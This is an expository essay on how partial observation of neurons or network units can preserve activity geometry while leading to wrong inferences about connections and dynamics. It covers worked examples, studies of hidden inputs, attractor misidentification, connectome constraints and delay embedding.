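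Their results also show why explanations need testing on new text. In Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model, 12 percent of weights passed the test on the text used to write the descriptions. Only 5 percent passed on new text, and only 0.4 percent passed when the description had to work reliably across ten further samples.

Researchers can hold out units as well as text. In the example with 150 kinds, about 22 of the next 100 neurons should belong to new kinds, and explaining all 100 would test this prediction. Holding out data matters most after a search for extreme cases. Even if no neuron had any real effect, the 1 percent with the highest noisy measurements would average about 2.7 standard deviations above zero. Measuring those neurons again on new inputs would remove this exaggeration.

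A researcher who knows what to look for can search every unit with suitable inputs. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built a system that compares groups of prompts, such as Spanish and non-Spanish text, and finds features that are more active on one group. It corrects for the number of features tested and uses a language model to discard unconvincing candidates, which leaves 0.2 to 4 percent of them. To test an explanation, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando used it mainly on features from sparse autoencoders, but it also worked on single neurons.

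Finding nothing in a search like this is stronger evidence of absence than finding nothing in a random sample, because the search covers every unit. The result still depends on the prompts, since a neuron for a rare feature may stay inactive on all of them. Ablation has the same limitation, because removing an inactive neuron changes nothing.

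## Can a sample get the geometry right and the mechanism wrong?

A sample of units can preserve every distance between activity patterns and still lead us to infer connections that don't exist. Distances are sums over units, so rescaling makes up for a missing unit if its activity differs between patterns in much the same way as that of the other units. A mechanism describes what causes each unit's activity, and those causes include unobserved units. If a model contains only the observed units, the influence of the unobserved ones has to be attributed to something else.

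### A hidden input that looks like a connection

Suppose a network has three units, H, A and B. H varies at random from one time step to the next, with a variance of 1. It excites A one step later and B two steps later, and A and B have no connection to each other:

A(t) = H(t − 1) + noise

B(t) = H(t − 2) + noise

The noise in A and B is independent and also has a variance of 1. An observer who records only A and B predicts B(t) from the previous activity of both units. A(t − 1) contains H(t − 2), the signal that reaches B at time t. The best weight on A is therefore the covariance of A(t − 1) and B(t), which is 1, divided by the variance of A, which is 2. The fitted model has a connection of strength 0.5 from A to B, and more data only makes the observer more certain of it. If the observer also recorded H, the weight on A would be zero.

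The same two units can reproduce the whole network's geometry exactly, up to scale. If an experimenter holds H at a different level for each input and averages out the noise, all three units have the same average activity on any given input. The distances between inputs measured from A and B, multiplied by √(3/2), then equal those measured from the whole network.

Soudry, Keshri and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient "Shotgun" Inference of Neural Connectivity from Highly Sub-sampled Activity Data*, call this the common input problem and warn that ignoring it makes estimates highly biased. Stimulating A would reveal the error here, because B would not respond.

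Stimulation helps less when a hidden unit relays signals between observed ones. *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions* (Brinkman, Rieke and colleagues, 2017) derives an approximate formula for this case in networks of spiking neurons. In this formula, the measured interaction from observed neuron A to observed neuron B is the direct interaction plus a contribution from every path from A to B through hidden neurons. Each contribution is the product of the connection strengths along the path and the *gains* of its hidden neurons, which measure how much their firing changes with their input.

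For example, suppose A excites B with strength 1. A also excites a hidden neuron with strength 1, which has a gain of 0.5 and inhibits B with strength −2. The total effect is 1 + 1 × 0.5 × (−2) = 0, so A appears to have no lasting effect on B. Because the inhibition arrives later than the excitation, B first becomes more likely to fire and then less likely. An experimenter who stimulated A would see the same response, since the signal would still travel through the hidden neuron.

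In a large network, the size of the error depends on how strong the connections are. Suppose 10,000 hidden neurons each provide a two-step path from A to B, with random signs and gains of 1. If a typical connection has strength 1/√N, or 0.01, each path contributes 0.0001, and together they typically add up to 0.01, as much as a direct connection. If a typical connection has strength 1/N, the paths add up to only 1 percent of a direct connection. Brinkman and colleagues likewise found that hidden neurons greatly change the measured interactions when connection strength scales as 1/√N but not when it scales as 1/N, and they cite experiments that support 1/√N scaling.

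### False connections with every unit observed

Recording the hidden units doesn't always solve the problem. Abhranil Das and Ila Fiete studied strongly recurrent networks, in which connections among the units make their activity highly correlated. Even with every unit observed, attempts to infer the connections in such networks typically overestimate connectivity and find connections where there are none, according to Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020).

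An inference method has to separate direct influences from correlations that arise through other units. If its statistical model doesn't match the network's real dynamics, the method infers false connections from some of these indirect correlations. Some mismatch is inevitable in a real brain, and Fiete Lab's *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (2020) reports that the resulting bias persists however much data one collects.

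Das and Fiete's remedy is to record shortly after a simple input has suppressed the network's activity and pushed it far from its usual state. Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020) reports that this could work better than applying sophisticated inference methods to ordinary activity. The approach is also less demanding than controlling each neuron separately.

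### Good fits with the wrong dynamics

A model with incorrect connections might still be right about how a circuit works in general. Neuroscientists often train an artificial recurrent network to reproduce recorded activity and then study that network in place of the brain. *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach on simulated circuits with known mechanisms.

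Two different circuits can keep a running total of an input. In a *line attractor*, one pattern of activity excites itself just enough to cancel its own decay, so the network can hold any total as a point along a line. Its connection matrix has one eigenvalue of 1, and the others are smaller. In a *feedforward chain*, each pattern passes the signal to the next and none sustains itself. All the eigenvalues are zero, and the memory lasts only as long as the signal takes to travel along the chain.

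Qian and colleagues recorded 5 percent of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a linear model with five internal variables to each set of recordings. Both models reproduced the recordings very well, and both were line attractors. In each model, the longest time constant was more than 64 times the second longest, whereas earlier studies had taken a ratio of 2 as a sign of a line attractor. But only the first circuit was actually a line attractor; the other was a chain. A model with few variables can't contain a long chain, so it can produce a long memory only with a pattern of activity that sustains itself.

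They then calculated which connections a model would learn from an unlimited recording of a linear network driven by noise. If the observer records the last few units of a long chain, the model correctly recovers the connections among them. But the first of these units receives its input from the hidden part of the chain, and the model replaces this input with a connection from the unit to itself. Applying their formula to an observer who records only the chain's final unit gives these values:

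| Units in the chain | Fitted self-connection (true value 0) | Apparent time constant (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.72 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 36 |

A signal that has passed through many units changes slowly, so neighbouring units have nearly the same activity. The final unit's own activity is then a good substitute for the input the observer can't see. As the chain grows, the self-connection approaches 1, the value for a perfect line attractor.

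The theory also identifies cases where partial recording is safe. If the connections are symmetric, the fitted model never has a longer time constant than the real network. A nearly perfect line attractor remains recognisable in a small sample if its self-sustaining pattern is spread randomly over the neurons. A line attractor found in a fitted model may therefore be real, but the finding alone doesn't rule out a chain.

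Qian and colleagues simulated networks with low-rank connectivity, in which a few shared patterns determine all the connections. Models fitted to 5 percent of the neurons contained a line attractor in one case and a plane of stable states in another, although the original networks had neither. Models of nonlinear networks had false stable states and repeating cycles. Several common fitting methods produced such errors, and adding units to represent the unrecorded neurons did not prevent them.

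The conditions were favourable, since the input was either known or pure noise and the model's units behaved like the real ones. But Qian and colleagues chose circuits that might cause problems, so their results don't show how often fitted models of real brains are wrong. A good fit is still weak evidence of the mechanism, just as the match in dimensionality between random networks and motor cortex was weak evidence of random wiring. Qian and colleagues recommend disturbing the activity directly and checking whether the model predicts the response.

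### Adding the wiring diagram

Knowing which connections exist can prevent some of these errors. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) describes a simulated zebrafish in which one population of neurons drives another. An unconstrained model largely missed this input and relied on false connections within the second population. A model given the possible connections between the populations, but not their strengths, recovered the signs and relative sizes of the real connections.

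In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) asked when a *connectome*, or complete wiring diagram, makes it possible to predict the activity of unrecorded neurons. They simulated several networks, including models of a fruit fly larva's movement circuit and an adult fly's system for tracking the direction of its head, both based on connectomes. They then gave a second network the same wiring but not the same single-neuron properties, such as gains, and trained it to match the activity of a sample of the first network's neurons.

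The trained network predicted the unrecorded neurons well above chance from a small number of recorded ones. The number required depended on the dimensionality of the activity, not the size of the network. Without the connectome, the prediction failed. A network of 1,000 neurons has up to a million connections. If the wiring is known and only each neuron's gain and baseline are unknown, there are just 2,000 numbers to estimate.

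This is a substantial answer to the problem that Qian and colleagues describe, but the wiring alone is often not enough. Beiran explains in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* that networks with the same connectome can have different dynamics because their neurons have different properties, so the recordings are needed to choose among them. The simulations also gave both networks the same kind of neuron, whereas a model of a real brain may use the wrong equations.

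For most brains, nobody has a complete connectome. Soudry and colleagues suggest recording many different subsets of neurons in turn, and Simeon (2026) tested a related method on simulated circuits in *Recovering Sparse Neural Connectivity from Partial Measurements*. The method combines the covariances from all sessions into one matrix and uses it to estimate the connections. The covariance of two neurons can be measured only if some session records both. If each session records a random tenth of 1,000 neurons, a given pair appears together in about 1 percent of sessions, and about 1,600 sessions are needed for a 95 percent chance of covering every pair. Choosing the subsets deliberately would reduce the number of sessions needed.

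### Using the past in place of missing units

One unit's past activity can sometimes reveal the current activity of units that weren't observed. Suppose unit 1's activity is cos θ and unit 2's is sin θ, where θ increases at a constant rate. An observer who sees only that unit 1 is at 0.5 can't tell whether θ is 60 or 300 degrees. But a quarter of a cycle earlier, unit 1 was at cos(θ − 90°), which equals sin θ, the current activity of unit 2. Unit 1's present and earlier values therefore give the current activity of both units.

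This technique is called *delay embedding*. In 1981, Floris Takens proved that if a system's states lie on a smooth, bounded K-dimensional surface, then 2K + 1 successive readings of almost any single variable uniquely identify the state. The theorem assumes that the system follows smooth, deterministic rules under which different states never merge, with no noise or changing outside input. The variable must also depend, at least indirectly, on everything the observer wants to recover, and a hidden unit that sends no signals to the observed ones, even through other units, does not affect their readings.

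The interval between readings matters too. In the circle example, a second reading taken a full cycle later repeats the first, and one taken half a cycle later only changes its sign. Even a valid interval may distort distances, because Takens's theorem guarantees only that different states stay different. With an interval of a tenth of a cycle, the circle becomes an ellipse about three times as long as it is wide.

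Delay embedding works best for prediction. Rupe, Vesselinov and Crutchfield (2022) explain in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics and Optimal Prediction of Partially-Observed Complex Systems* that models based on past readings implicitly account for the missing variables. For systems with few observable variables, such as rivers and groundwater, these models consistently predict better than models built from physical laws. But they don't reveal how the variables influence one another. When Qian and colleagues applied delay embedding to their two memory circuits, it did not appear to distinguish the line attractor from the chain.

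### Random projections and collective activity

Preserved distances also reveal little about which units tend to be active together. Di Carlo and colleagues tried to describe this joint activity in 1,416 neurons of the mouse hippocampus, treating each neuron as either firing or silent at any moment. They used *maximum entropy* models, which spread probability as evenly as possible across activity patterns while matching a chosen set of measurements. Under the *minimax entropy* principle, the best measurements to match are those that give the model the least randomness.

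One of Di Carlo and colleagues' models matched every neuron's average activity and the variances and covariances of 30 random projections of the whole population. They used it to predict how often different numbers of neurons fire at once. The predictions were wrong, and almost the same as those of a model in which all neurons are independent. Matching the 30 projections lowered the entropy by less than 1 bit, out of a total of well over 100 bits.

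This doesn't contradict the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma. An observer can estimate the squared distance between two patterns from the 30 projections of each, with a relative standard deviation of 26 percent, whether or not the neurons are correlated. The maximum entropy model uses only averages over the whole recording, which don't determine the projections of any particular pattern.

Those averages also contain little information about correlations. The variance of a weighted sum of neurons is

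Σ wᵢ² Cᵢᵢ + Σ wᵢwⱼ Cᵢⱼ

where Cᵢᵢ is the variance of one neuron and the second sum runs over the covariances of all pairs of different neurons. With random weights, the second sum is zero on average, which leaves the variance that independent neurons would have.

For example, suppose all 1,416 neurons have a variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.01. The variance of their total activity is about 15 times what it would be without correlations, because all the covariances add up. The variance of a typical random projection changes by only about 1 percent. Random projections preserve distances because they favor no direction, and for the same reason they are unlikely to align closely with the one direction in which the neurons act together.

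Principal components were more informative projections, but models that matched only the variance along each one still described the data badly. Di Carlo and colleagues obtained an accurate model by choosing the projections and matching the full distribution of activity along each one.

### When all the weights are available

A researcher can look up the connections in an artificial network instead of inferring them. Someone who analysed only the activity of A and B in the three-unit example would make the same mistake as a neuroscientist, but could correct it by reading the weight from A to B, which is zero. They could also change any unit's activity and observe the effect. Outsiders can do neither if a company keeps a model's weights private.

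Access to the weights also helps predict how a network will learn. In the theories of wide networks that Zavatone-Veth and colleagues review, this prediction requires Gram matrices of both the activity and the gradients of the output. The gradient matrices are easy to compute in an artificial network, but there is no established way to estimate them reliably from neural recordings.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares what an observer can establish about small simulated networks with and without full access. It studies *integrated information*, which comes from a theory of consciousness and measures how far a system works as a whole. When one of four units went unrecorded, networks with values from 0 to 1.13 bits, out of a possible 1.21, could produce exactly the same one-step recordings, so no amount of this data could determine the value. In networks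 with several hidden units, directly setting just one of them resolved an ambiguity that longer recordings could not.

With full access, the main difficulty is the number of experiments needed. A study by He and colleagues tested claims about which attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, carry a language model's answer. They replaced the activity of a set of heads with activity from another input and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. In models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, they confirmed 220 of 223 claims about circuits at a chosen error rate. Halving the gap between a set's success rate and the threshold for counting as a circuit roughly quadruples the number of tests needed.

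The number of possible circuits is a harder limit. Every weight in GPT-2 small is public, but testing every subset of its 144 attention heads would take about 2 × 10^43 tests. He et al. tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads.
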